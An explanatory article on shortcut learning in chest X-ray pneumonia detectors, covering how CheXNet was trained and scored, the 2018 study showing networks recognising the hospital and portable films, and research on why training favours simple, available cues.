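# Narrow competence in neural networks, and why a pneumonia detector exploits any signal in its data

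## What a pneumonia detector is trained to do

A pneumonia detector is a program that takes a chest X-ray and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which its makers read as the probability that the image shows pneumonia. Since 2017 the best-known detectors have been neural networks, mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers (parameters) set by training on examples rather than by a programmer. Such a network has one narrow competence, scoring chest X-rays, and cannot ask about a cough or take a temperature. Researchers have found more than once that a network can score well by using features of the image unrelated to infected lungs, such as marks that identify the hospital. This happens because of what people give the network during training and what they score it on.

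### Pneumonia on film

Pneumonia is inflammation of the lung caused by infection. Healthy lung is mostly air, which lets X-rays through, so it looks dark on the image. In pneumonia, fluid and inflammatory cells fill the small air spaces, so the affected part blocks more of the X-rays and shows up as a white patch. Radiologists call this consolidation. The patch is a *finding*, a feature of the image that the disease itself produces.

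Other conditions produce white patches too, among them heart failure, bleeding, collapsed lung tissue and some tumours. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) acknowledged in *CheXNet*, the Stanford paper that introduced the most famous detector, that pneumonia often looks vague on film and can mimic harmless abnormalities. A widely used dataset has separate labels for pneumonia, consolidation and "infiltration" (a loose word for hazy shadowing), but the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner (2019) remarked in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* that doctors can rarely tell the three apart without clinical information. A shadow that suggests pneumonia in a patient with fever and a cough suggests something else in a patient with a failing heart and no fever.

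Rajpurkar and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a view from the side, not just the usual frontal X-ray. CT, which builds up cross-sections of the chest, remains the gold standard, according to the 2026 review *Advances in thoracic ultrasound*. Another 2026 review, *Ten Questions on Using Lung Ultrasonography to Diagnose and Manage Pneumonia*, reports that lung ultrasound in emergency departments cut diagnostic uncertainty about pneumonia from 73% to 14%, and that most of the initial uncertainty came from the X-ray.

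### Where the labels come from

Training a network requires images with answers attached, called *labels*, such as "pneumonia: yes". CheXNet's training images came from ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 frontal X-rays from 30,805 patients that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released in 2017. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017), which describes the first version of the collection, explains that software produced the labels by searching the radiologists' written reports for the names of diseases and discarding mentions that the report negated or hedged. Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* gives the usual justification, that labelling hundreds of thousands of images by hand is impractical.

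The software makes mistakes, and pneumonia is one of the findings it labels less accurately. Wang and colleagues checked it against reports that people had annotated. It found 93% of the pneumonia reports, but only 66% of the reports it marked as pneumonia were correct (the check included just 40 pneumonia reports, so these figures are rough). Oakden-Rayner looked at 50 images labelled as pneumonia and could accept the label for 60% of them on a lenient reading and 50% on a reading closer to clinical practice. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce a report from a Boston dataset whose conclusion was that there was no consolidation to suggest pneumonia, although the labelling software had marked the patient as having it.

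Even with a perfect text search, the labels would not always match the disease. That Boston report opens with the patient's fever and the reason for the visit, a pneumonia check, so the radiologist knew things that were not in the X-ray. A label can therefore reflect the patient's history as well as the X-ray. *CheXpert* (2019), which describes a similar collection from Stanford Hospital, kept pneumonia on its list of labels "despite being a clinical diagnosis", to stand for images that suggested infection.

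### How the network learns

Training repeats one short routine a great many times. The computer shrinks an X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through the network, which outputs a probability p. A formula, the *loss*, then measures how badly p fits the label. For a single image, CheXNet's loss is

loss = −w₊ · y · log p − w₋ · (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

Here y is 1 if the image has the pneumonia label and 0 if it does not, so only one of the two terms applies to each image. The weights w₊ and w₋ adjust for how rare pneumonia is. Its *prevalence*, the share of images or patients that have the disease, was about 1% in the first version of the NIH collection (1,062 images of 108,948). CheXNet sets w₊ to the share of images without the label and w₋ to the share with it, or roughly 0.99 and 0.01, so that the pneumonia images have the same total weight as all the others. The loss for a pneumonia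 image is about 0.10 if the network gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.28 if the network gives it 0.1.

Next the computer works out whether raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced the loss, and moves each one slightly in the better direction. Then it repeats the process with the next images. CheXNet was trained on 16 images at a time, so each pass through its 98,637 training images took about 6,200 rounds of adjustment. Its developers kept the version with the lowest loss on a separate validation set. Training takes little equipment. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) reports that each stage of training for a successor model, with about 7 million parameters per network, took around 20 hours on one graphics card.

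The training routine doesn't specify where to look or what a lung is. Each label applies to a whole image and doesn't mark the location of any pneumonia. The image affects the loss only through p, so two networks that output the same probabilities get the same loss, even if one responds to consolidation and the other to lettering in the corner of the film. CheXNet's training procedure also flips images left to right at random, a standard way to add variety to a dataset. This puts the heart on the wrong side of the chest, and the loss has no term for that. Pranav Rajpurkar told Practical Patient Care that the only signal reaching the model was whether it had made an error, and that no other expert knowledge went in. The engineers choose the network's design and starting values, but neither choice supplies any anatomy. CheXNet's starting values came from a network trained on ImageNet, a large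 collection of everyday photographs.

A cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a finding is a *shortcut*. The lettering would be one if it appeared mostly on films from a hospital with a lot of pneumonia. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons as a toy example. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned the positions. Shape would have worked just as well on the training pictures, and so would the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in those pictures showed which rule people intended. The design of convolutional networks, such as CheXNet,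 rules out this particular shortcut, but they can still use other cues, such as surface texture and background.

In medical data, shortcuts often come from a *confounder*, a variable linked to both how the image looks and how likely the disease is. Kooi (2022), in *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis*, imagines two sites that supply chest scans. One uses only Siemens scanners and has more smokers living nearby, so its scans show more smoking-related lung nodules. The site is the confounder, and a model can use the look of a Siemens scan, which has no medical meaning, as a shortcut for predicting these nodules.

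### What the scores measure

At a prevalence of 1%, a program that always answered "no pneumonia" would be right 99% of the time, so accuracy is nearly useless here. The most common alternative is the *AUC*, the chance that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The version of CheXNet that handles all 14 conditions in the NIH collection had an AUC of 0.768 for pneumonia, so the image with the pneumonia label scored higher in about 77 of 100 such pairs. The best earlier result was 0.713.

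AUC depends only on the order of the scores. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the disease is present. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a probability of 0.3, about 30 of them have pneumonia. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. CheXNet's weighted loss almost guarantees poor calibration. A network that ignored the image would do best under that loss by answering 0.5 every time, even though the true rate is about 1 in 100. Anyone who wanted to use CheXNet's output as a probability would have to correct it first.

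All of these scores depend on which hospitals the test images come from. An *internal test* uses unseen images from the hospitals that supplied the training data, such as NIH films that CheXNet was not trained on. An *external test* uses images from other hospitals, such as Stanford films for the same network. Kooi gives an example of how much the results can differ. Suppose a model catches every case on one manufacturer's machines and half the cases on another's. If the first manufacturer supplies 90% of the images, the model catches 95% of cases overall. At a hospital with the opposite mix, it catches 55%. Shortcuts are even harder to spot with an internal test, because the cue still predicts the label as it did in training.

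### CheXNet and the four radiologists

The Stanford group released CheXNet in November 2017, claiming that it detected pneumonia better than practising radiologists. Andrew Ng, who led the group, asked on Twitter whether radiologists should be worried about their jobs. Stanford's announcement, *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists* (Kubota, 2017), described the task as diagnosis.

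The test behind the claim used 420 NIH images. Four Stanford radiologists, with between 4 and 28 years of experience, labelled them without patient histories or side views. There was no independent record of who had pneumonia, so the researchers scored each reader against the other four, counting the network as a fifth reader. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a reader's pneumonia calls that were right with the share of pneumonia cases the reader caught. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. The difference was barely statistically significant (95% interval 0.005 to 0.084). One radiologist scored 0.442, slightly higher than the network.

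An F1 of 0.39 among experienced specialists means that they often disagreed about which films showed pneumonia, as one would expect if the film doesn't settle the question. CheXNet was somewhat better than the average radiologist at matching what other readers would call pneumonia, on a single view and without the patient's history. That is a real result, but it is far from diagnosing the disease, as radiologists immediately pointed out in reply to Ng. They also complained about the text-mined labels. Rajpurkar answered that the test labels came from radiologists, not the software. That seems methodologically sound for the test, but it doesn't address where the images came from. All 420 test images came from the NIH collection, like the training data, so this was an internal test.

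The group was more careful in its peer-reviewed 2018 paper. Nine radiologists took part, and the reference was now the majority vote of three chest specialists. For pneumonia, the new model had an AUC of 0.851 against the radiologists' 0.823, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model read the 420 films in a minute and a half, while the radiologists took four hours on average. Rajpurkar and colleagues named two main limitations: patient histories and earlier films were unavailable, and all the images came from one institution.

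### The savant comparison

The Economist's 2018 leader *AI, radiology and the future of work* called deep learning "a sort of electronic idiot-savant", very good at one mental task and unable to handle others. It also compared it to a pocket calculator, which is better than anyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The term "idiot savant" goes back to 1887, when the physician John Langdon Down used it for people with an intellectual disability and one extraordinary gift. It is now dated and insulting, and "savant syndrome" has replaced it, as PsychiatryOnline's *Tonight I saw a miracle* points out.

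CheXNet resembles a person who can name the weekday of any date in that it performs very well on one measure and has no competence around it. It is less clear whether the comparison fits general models, which answer questions about all sorts of images. The comparison also overstates what CheXNet has been shown to do, because the person really can name the weekday, in any setting. A high AUC shows that a detector can predict labels on a certain collection of films, and skill at recognising pneumonia is only one possible explanation.

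Three separate claims are mixed up in the comparison, and the evidence for them is not equally good.

- Training uses any signal that predicts the label, whether it is a finding or a shortcut. The loss function makes this likely, but it remains partly an empirical matter. The claim would be in trouble if networks reliably passed over easy cues whenever a real finding was there to learn.
- Clinicians reason differently. They know what pneumonia is, and can dismiss the lettering on a film as irrelevant. But they also lean on context, such as the fever and the reason for the referral, and people take shortcuts too: Geirhos and colleagues mention students who learn a chapter by rote and do well on multiple-choice exams. So the contrast may be smaller than it looks.
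- A high test score does not license deployment. This could hold even for a network that does look at the lungs, since scanners and patients differ from one hospital to the next. The direct way to find out is an external test, which a study of three hospital systems carried out in 2018.

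## The pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

CheXNet's developers had tested it only internally, on NIH films. A group based largely at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, later rebuilt the network and tested it on films from elsewhere. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) report that the network did significantly worse at an outside hospital in three of five comparisons, and that the highest score in the study depended a good deal on the network's ability to identify which hospital a film came from.

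### Three hospital systems

The study covered 158,323 frontal X-rays: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana University's patient network. According to the labels, pneumonia prevalence was 1.2% at the NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in the Indiana network.

Some of that gap reflects differences between the patients. Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average, compared with 47 at the NIH and 50 in Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's films were *portable X-rays*, which a technician takes at the bedside, usually because the patient is too ill to be moved. The Indiana films all came from outpatients.

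A Mount Sinai film was about 28 times as likely as an NIH film to have the pneumonia label, but some of that difference also comes from how the films were labelled. The NIH's software threw out hedged mentions of a disease. For Mount Sinai, the researchers labelled 405 reports by hand, counting a film as positive even if the radiologist only raised pneumonia as a possibility, then trained a text classifier on those reports to label the rest. In Indiana, people read the reports and assigned the labels. An earlier version of the paper, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), reports that in a test on 122 held-back reports, the Mount Sinai classifier caught 34 of the 41 that were positive for pneumonia and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 81.

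The researchers trained three models with CheXNet's design, one on NIH films, one on Mount Sinai films and one on both. They set aside a fifth of the patients at each of these hospitals for testing, so no patient appeared in both training and test films. They kept all the Indiana films for the external test.

### Scores at home and away

The AUCs for pneumonia were as follows.

| Training films | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Tested on Indiana |
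|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH network scored 0.055 lower at Mount Sinai than at its own hospital, and the Mount Sinai network scored 0.085 lower at the NIH. Both drops were statistically significant. Neither network did significantly worse in Indiana than at its own hospital. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new films from those hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885).

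The score of 0.815 was the best that any of the three networks had in Indiana, and it was higher than the same network's scores on NIH films alone and on Mount Sinai films alone. The last drop therefore doesn't show a failure in Indiana, and the high score of 0.931 needs explaining instead.

The figure of 0.931 is a poor guide to how many false alarms the network raised in Indiana. For each test, the researchers chose a cut-off at which the network caught at least 95% of the pneumonia films, as a screening programme might. On the pooled films, the jointly trained network then flagged 29% of the films without pneumonia. In Indiana it flagged 77% of them, raising about 2,900 false alarms while catching 38 of the 39 pneumonia cases. Even this result was generous, because the researchers chose the cut-off using Indiana's own labels, which a hospital installing such a program would not yet have.

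Calibration worsened more than ranking did. A calibration slope of 1 means the observed rate of disease rises as fast as the predicted probability. The Mount Sinai network had a slope of 0.047 on NIH films, where its probabilities were far too high. The NIH network had a slope of 10.4 on Mount Sinai films, where its probabilities were far too low.

### Why the pooled score was higher than both its parts

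When the test films come from two hospitals, many of the pairs an AUC counts contain one film from each hospital. The pooled test had 8,388 Mount Sinai films and 22,062 NIH films. At the published prevalences, about 2,869 of the Mount Sinai films and 265 of the NIH films would have the pneumonia label, which gives the following mix.

| Film with pneumonia | Film without pneumonia | Share of all pairs | Result if Mount Sinai films always score higher |
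|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73% | Right |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18% | Tie |
| NIH | NIH | 7% | Tie |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 2% | Wrong |

Suppose a rule ignores the lungs and labels every Mount Sinai film positive and every NIH film negative. It correctly labels 2,869 of the 3,134 films with pneumonia, a sensitivity of about 92%, and 21,797 of the 27,316 films without it, a specificity of about 80%. The AUC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, which here is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues calculated the AUC of this rule after outside reviewers had seen their analysis, and report 0.861.

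So a program given only the hospital's name beats every single-hospital score in the table. It would be useless to a doctor at either hospital, because it gives every patient there the same answer.

By the same arithmetic, pairs from within one hospital contribute about 0.20 to the jointly trained network's AUC (0.18 × 0.805 plus 0.07 × 0.733), so the other 0.73 has to come from the mixed pairs. To reach that, the network must have scored the Mount Sinai film higher in at least about 98% of the pairs that combined a Mount Sinai pneumonia film with an NIH film without pneumonia. When both films came from the same hospital, it ranked between 73% and 81% of pairs correctly. If it had done no better on the mixed pairs, its pooled AUC would have been about 0.80.

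The obvious explanation is that the network had learned to recognise the hospital and to raise or lower its score accordingly. Doing so reduces the loss, because a Mount Sinai film was more likely to have the label. Another explanation is that Mount Sinai's patients were older and sicker, and perhaps their films had more white patches. The network trained only on Mount Sinai films gives some support to this second explanation. It could not have learned that NIH films were low-risk, yet it too performed better on the pooled films (0.862) than on either hospital's films separately. A difference between the patients can evidently produce part of the effect without any learned link between hospital and disease.

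### Changing the prevalence on purpose

To separate these explanations, Zech and colleagues built five artificial groups of 20,000 patients, with 10,000 from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, with equal rates in men and women. The groups differed in how many of the pneumonia cases came from each hospital. The researchers trained a network on each group, then tested it on new films with the same split and on the Indiana films.

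| Prevalence at NIH | Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, knowing the hospital did not help predict the label, and the network did about as well in Indiana as on the internal test films. As the prevalences diverged in either direction, the internal score rose and the Indiana score fell. In the two groups with the largest difference in prevalence, a rule based on the hospital alone would have an AUC of about 0.76, so any network that could recognise the hospital could use it to predict the label much better than chance.

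This experiment is the study's strongest evidence about cause. Real hospitals differ in their patients, scanners and labelling methods, and any of these might explain a difference in scores. In the experiment, the researchers kept the same two hospitals and changed how strongly the hospital predicted the label. If the jointly trained network had scored well only because Mount Sinai's patients looked sicker, the task should have been harder in the reversed groups, where nearly all the pneumonia was at the NIH. Instead, the internal AUC rose from 0.739 to 0.849.

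The evidence that this does harm elsewhere is weaker. All five networks were tested on the same 3,807 Indiana films, but only 39 of those were pneumonia cases, and the 95% intervals for the best and worst Indiana scores overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730). The published significance tests compare each network's internal score with its own Indiana score, so they don't establish whether the lopsided networks did worse in Indiana than the balanced one. Any decline might also have come from less variety in the disease itself, since almost every example of pneumonia in the most lopsided groups came from one hospital.

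A similar shortcut appeared in breast screening. Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, trained a cancer detector on American and British mammograms. Cancer was present in 0.9% of the American screening exams they tested and 31.4% of the British ones. The detector had an AUC of 0.945 on the pooled exams, but only 0.838 on the American exams and 0.892 on the British, which they call the AUC paradox. When they retrained it with cancers and non-cancers drawn equally from both countries, the pooled score fell to 0.920 while the separate scores rose to 0.861 and 0.918. Removing the shortcut made the detector better on each country's exams, but someone looking only at the pooled score would have thought it had got worse.

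In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that balancing the data sometimes failed to help with chest X-rays. They also found that adding a second hospital's films to the training data lowered accuracy for the worst-served group of patients in 43% of the settings they tried.

### Recognising the hospital and the department

A network can use the hospital as a shortcut only if it can identify the hospital from the film. Zech and colleagues checked this by training a separate network to identify the hospital system. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films, 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films and 737 of 771 Indiana films.

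Technicians place small metal letters in the field of view to mark the patient's left or right side. Each hospital had its own style of letter, which gave the network a strong clue to where a film came from, but it could identify the hospital without them. Zech and colleagues divided each film into 49 squares and examined the network's prediction for each square. Across 100 NIH films, an average of about 36 squares were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the letters would not have solved the problem. They suggest that differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images leave traces over most of the film.

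A network trained on portable X-rays from a single hospital, Mount Sinai, could also tell whether a film came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and it made no mistakes on 6,254 test films. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a pneumonia detector could use the department as a shortcut too.

The researchers found out only afterwards why a perfect score was so easy. The wards used machines made by Konica Minolta, and the emergency department used Fujifilm. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images in inverted colours, with air white instead of black, and they also had distinctive lettering. Worryingly, the researchers, several of whom worked at Mount Sinai, learned of the difference only by going through the images by hand. A hospital that trains a detector only on its own films, for its own use, could have the same problem without knowing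 it.

Later studies confirm that such traces are common, though hospitals are not always so easy to tell apart. Rafferty and Rajan restricted four public collections to one standard view and trained a network to identify which collection each film came from. It recognised practically all the Boston, NIH and Spanish films and 90% of the Stanford ones. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, fitted a simple classifier to the features that each of 18 public image models extracts from a chest X-ray. The classifier could identify the scanner's manufacturer, out of 15, for 86% of films, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common one. It could identify the institution, out of 37, for 47% of films, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common. Those institutions belonged to three health systems and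 may well have shared equipment and software. The near-perfect scores in the 2018 study are probably due in part to how little its three collections had in common.

These findings show that information about the hospital is available, but not that a network trained to detect pneumonia uses it. The artificial groups provide that evidence for networks trained on two hospitals at once. For a network trained on the NIH films alone, like CheXNet, the evidence comes from heat maps.

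### Portable labels and image edges

John Zech, the study's first author, wrote about these maps in a blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* He had trained a network on the NIH films and wanted to know which parts of a film were raising or lowering its predictions. For each of the 49 squares he calculated

ln(probability of disease judged from that square ÷ prevalence in the collection)

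The result is positive where a square suggests more risk than average and negative where it suggests less. Heat maps like this are an inexact guide to what a network used, and Zech showed only a few films, but some of the patterns are hard to dismiss.

He began with cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. In the first film, the heart raised the network's prediction, as it should, but so did the edges of the image, the word PORTABLE and the letter marking the patient's left side. In a second film, from an ordinary fixed machine, the heart again raised the prediction, but the area around the side marker lowered it. The network seemed to be using the heart and then adjusting for the type of machine. This is a reasonable way to guess, because many patients who need a bedside X-ray have advanced heart disease.

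The problem was worse in the pneumonia films. The network gave one film a pneumonia probability of only 5%, but that put it in the top 2.5% of the collection. The suspicious shadows were in the lower half of the right lung, yet two of the most worrying squares there lowered the score, and the bottom edge of the image raised it most. Another film ranked above 88% of the collection. The shadow in its upper right lung lowered the score heavily, but the edges, the side markers and the word PORTABLE kept it high. The network correctly ranked both films highly but had apparently missed the disease. In other films it did respond to the finding in the lung. Zech guesses that the network relied more on cues outside the lungs for pneumonia than for cardiomegaly because pneumonia is harder to see.

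Zech told NPR, in *How Can Doctors Be Sure*, that the network "was being a good machine-learning model" and "aggressively using all available information" in the image. (NPR says that the portable machine raised a score for tuberculosis, apparently confusing his work with a Stanford tuberculosis project in the same report. His own post concerns pneumonia and cardiomegaly.) Mount Sinai's press release, *Artificial Intelligence May Fall Short When Analyzing Data Across Multiple Health Systems* (2018), said that the networks had "cheated". Zech's description seems better, because cheating means breaking a rule and the training objective had no rule about where to look.

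An external test can catch a shortcut that is peculiar to one hospital, such as the style of its side markers, but it may miss one that follows from ordinary medical practice. Doctors everywhere order portable X-rays for patients who are too ill to get up, so a network that treats "portable" as a sign of pneumonia could do well at a new hospital too. But the doctor who ordered the X-ray already knows it is portable, and wants to know what is in the lungs. Zech could not measure how much the network depended on this cue, because the NIH collection does not record which X-rays were portable.

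### How far the results reach

The main weakness is the Indiana test, which included only 39 pneumonia films, so the 95% intervals for the three networks' scores are each at least 0.14 wide. The paper's abstract says that the two single-hospital networks had "equivalent" performance in Indiana and at home. That is too strong, because the Mount Sinai network scored 0.046 lower in Indiana, and a test with so few cases could easily miss a real drop of that size.

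The differences in labelling are harder to deal with. The Mount Sinai labels included possible pneumonia and the NIH labels mostly did not, so a network that recognised the hospital also recognised which labelling method had been used. Some of the drop in performance between hospitals may come from this difference in what counted as pneumonia, and reading the lungs more carefully would not remove that part of the drop. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the patient detail to work out which differences between the hospitals mattered most. They also did not fix an analysis plan in advance, and they added the tests of hospital and department recognition after seeing the pneumonia results.

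The single-hospital networks still worked to some extent on films from Indiana, with AUCs of 0.725 and 0.756, well above chance. How well a network works at another hospital seems to depend heavily on the pair of hospitals. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven network designs on NIH films and averaged each design's AUC over six labels. The averages were between 0.48 and 0.54 on Stanford films, no better than chance, but between 0.72 and 0.90 on films from a Spanish hospital.

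The Indiana result is also evidence that the networks had learned something about pneumonia itself. Every film there came from an outpatient, so the word PORTABLE can hardly have helped, and all the films came from a single hospital system, so recognising the hospital could not help. Age or some other cue may account for part of the score, but much of it most plausibly came from the lungs. Using the hospital as a shortcut would have helped most in training the network on both hospitals, yet that network also had the highest score in Indiana. It was trained on several times as many films as the networks in the artificial groups, and it seems to have learned both the shortcut and some real signs of pneumonia.

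## Why training rewards any signal that predicts the label

In the artificial groups built from Mount Sinai and NIH films, the networks' internal scores rose as the hospital became a better predictor of the label. The loss function is enough to explain that rise, but not why networks in simpler experiments often rely on a shortcut even when a better cue is present and could predict the label on its own.

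### Where the loss is smallest

Without its weights, CheXNet's loss is the standard formula known as *cross-entropy*, or log loss. Imagine a very large training set in which many films are alike in every respect the network can detect, and a share q of them have the pneumonia label. The network has to give all of them the same probability p, so its average loss on them is

L(p) = −q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p)

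The slope of this curve is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the loss is smallest when p equals q. The best possible output is therefore the true probability of the label given everything in the image, including the side marker and the traces of the hospital's image processing as well as the lungs.

The class weights in CheXNet's loss don't change this conclusion. They multiply the odds of the label by w₊/w₋, or about 99, which raises the target for every film but keeps the films in the same order.

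A network can lower its training loss by recognising which hospital a film came from, without using any information about the lungs. If a training set has equal numbers of films from Mount Sinai, where 34.2% are labelled as pneumonia, and the NIH, where 1.2% are, a network that ignores the image does best by predicting a 17.7% probability of pneumonia for every film. Its average loss is 0.467. A network that recognises only the hospital predicts 34.2% or 1.2%, and its average loss is 0.354, about a quarter lower.

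The same holds for any cue. Adding a cue can lower a network's expected cross-entropy loss by at most the *mutual information* between the cue and the label, given what the network already uses. This quantity is never negative, and it is zero only if the cue adds no information about the label. The argument assumes the best possible network and unlimited data, which real training only approximates.

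### One finding, two hospitals

If a certain kind of white patch is five times as common in films with the pneumonia label as in films without it, its *likelihood ratio* is 5. To update a probability, one converts it to odds, multiplies by the likelihood ratio and converts back.

| Hospital | Prevalence | Odds before seeing the patch | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 34.2% | 0.520 | 2.60 | 72% |
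| NIH | 1.2% | 0.0121 | 0.0607 | 5.7% |

Each answer is correct for its hospital. The patch multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 5, but the starting odds are about 43 times as high for a Mount Sinai film as for an NIH film, so in this example the hospital affects the odds far more than the patch does.

The network's probabilities can be wrong at a hospital it wasn't trained on. At a third hospital with a prevalence of 10%, a film with the patch should get 36%. The network will instead output 72% if that hospital's films look like Mount Sinai's, or 5.7% if they look like the NIH's. Since every film there has the same style, all the odds are wrong by the same factor and the ranking doesn't change, so the AUC wouldn't reveal the error. This fits the 2018 study, where calibration suffered more than ranking when networks were moved between hospitals.

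The network also ranks films less accurately if the new hospital has two kinds of machine. Suppose half the hospital's films look like Mount Sinai's and half like the NIH's, the type of machine is unrelated to who is ill, and the patch appears in 56% of films with pneumonia and 11% of those without, which gives the ratio of 5. The network then assigns a 21% probability of pneumonia to a film without the patch from the first machine, but only 5.7% to a film with the patch from the second. Its AUC is 0.61, while a program that looked only for the patch would score 0.72. On equal numbers of films from the two training hospitals, however, the network's AUC is 0.87, so it would score higher than the patch-only program in an internal test.

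### Cues that come first

In the cases so far, the shortcut has been useful because the finding leaves the label in doubt. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) separates these cases from tasks in which one cue settles the label, such as classifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities. In practice, networks trained on that task also use the person's sex. The calculation above does not explain why, since a network could reach zero loss from the hair alone.

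Pneumonia belongs mostly in the first group, because a chest film often doesn't settle the diagnosis. The loss calculation already explains why a detector would use the hospital as a signal. But the research on the second group helps explain why a network might rely on a shortcut more than the statistics justify, or fail to learn a clearly visible finding.

Part of the reason is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to find simple rules. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined pairs of pictures, one above the other. A handwritten 0 always came with a photograph of a car, and a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. They trained four standard image networks, including the design that CheXNet uses, on 50,000 of these pairs. All four relied entirely on the digit. Shuffling the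 photographs among the test pictures hardly changed the networks' scores, while shuffling the digits left the scores unrelated to the label. One of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

The digit was a perfect cue, so networks could ignore the photograph without losing accuracy. Shah and colleagues therefore built a numerical dataset in which the simple cue could give the right answer only 95% of the time, while each of many complicated cues was always right. The simple cue needed only one cut-off to separate the classes, whereas the classes alternated in seven bands along each complicated cue. Networks trained on the complicated cues alone reached 100% accuracy. When the simple cue was added, networks of six sizes all ended up at about 95% on new examples and made no use of the better cues.

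This is strong evidence that a network can miss a better cue, but the setting is artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers have relied on semi-synthetic images like these because nobody had a general definition of a "feature". It isn't obvious, for example, how to count the bands in a patch of consolidation on an X-ray.

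Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how well a cue predicts the label (its *predictivity*) from how easily a network can extract it (its *availability*). They compare each trained network with a statistically optimal classifier, because some use of a shortcut can be optimal. In one experiment, the better cue was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the researchers made the shortcut's signal 64 times as strong. The networks relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier did, and this excess was larger in networks with more layers.

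In the next experiment, each picture contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape predicted the label. Enlarging the circle made a standard image network rely more on its colour. With the circle four times as large, the network relied on its colour too much even when the square's colour predicted the label more accurately.

The size of a cue may well matter in chest X-rays too. Pneumonia can occupy a small part of one lung, while signs of which hospital took the X-ray cover most of the image. The hospital would then be a highly available cue, though Hermann and colleagues did not test X-rays.

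### Why the better cue doesn't catch up

Simplicity and availability explain which cue a network learns first. Puli and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why the network doesn't learn the better cue in the many rounds of training that follow.

One proposed reason is *gradient starvation*, which Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues described in a 2021 paper of that name. Under cross-entropy, the strength with which an image pushes the network's raw score up or down is the difference between the predicted probability, p, and the label, y. An image labeled 1 pushes with a strength of 0.5 when p is 0.5, but only 0.01 when p is 0.99. If a shortcut already gets most of the images right, those images barely push the score, and the network doesn't learn the finding in them.

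To counter this, Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on large scores to keep the network from learning one cue so much more strongly than the others. Puli and colleagues tried the penalty on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 70.8% to 80.5%. But Puli and colleagues also give a simple case in which the penalty works even though the starvation proof's assumptions don't hold, so they think it works for a different reason.

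Their own explanation is about *margins*, meaning how far a raw score lies on the correct side of zero. With labels written as +1 and −1, cross-entropy becomes

loss = log(1 + exp(−margin))

The training loss never reaches zero, so training can keep lowering it by making the scores larger. If the data allow a perfect fit, a simple linear model gradually approaches the rule that classifies every training example correctly by at least a fixed margin, using the smallest possible weights. A cue with large values needs only a small weight, which gives it an advantage over a more accurate cue with small values.

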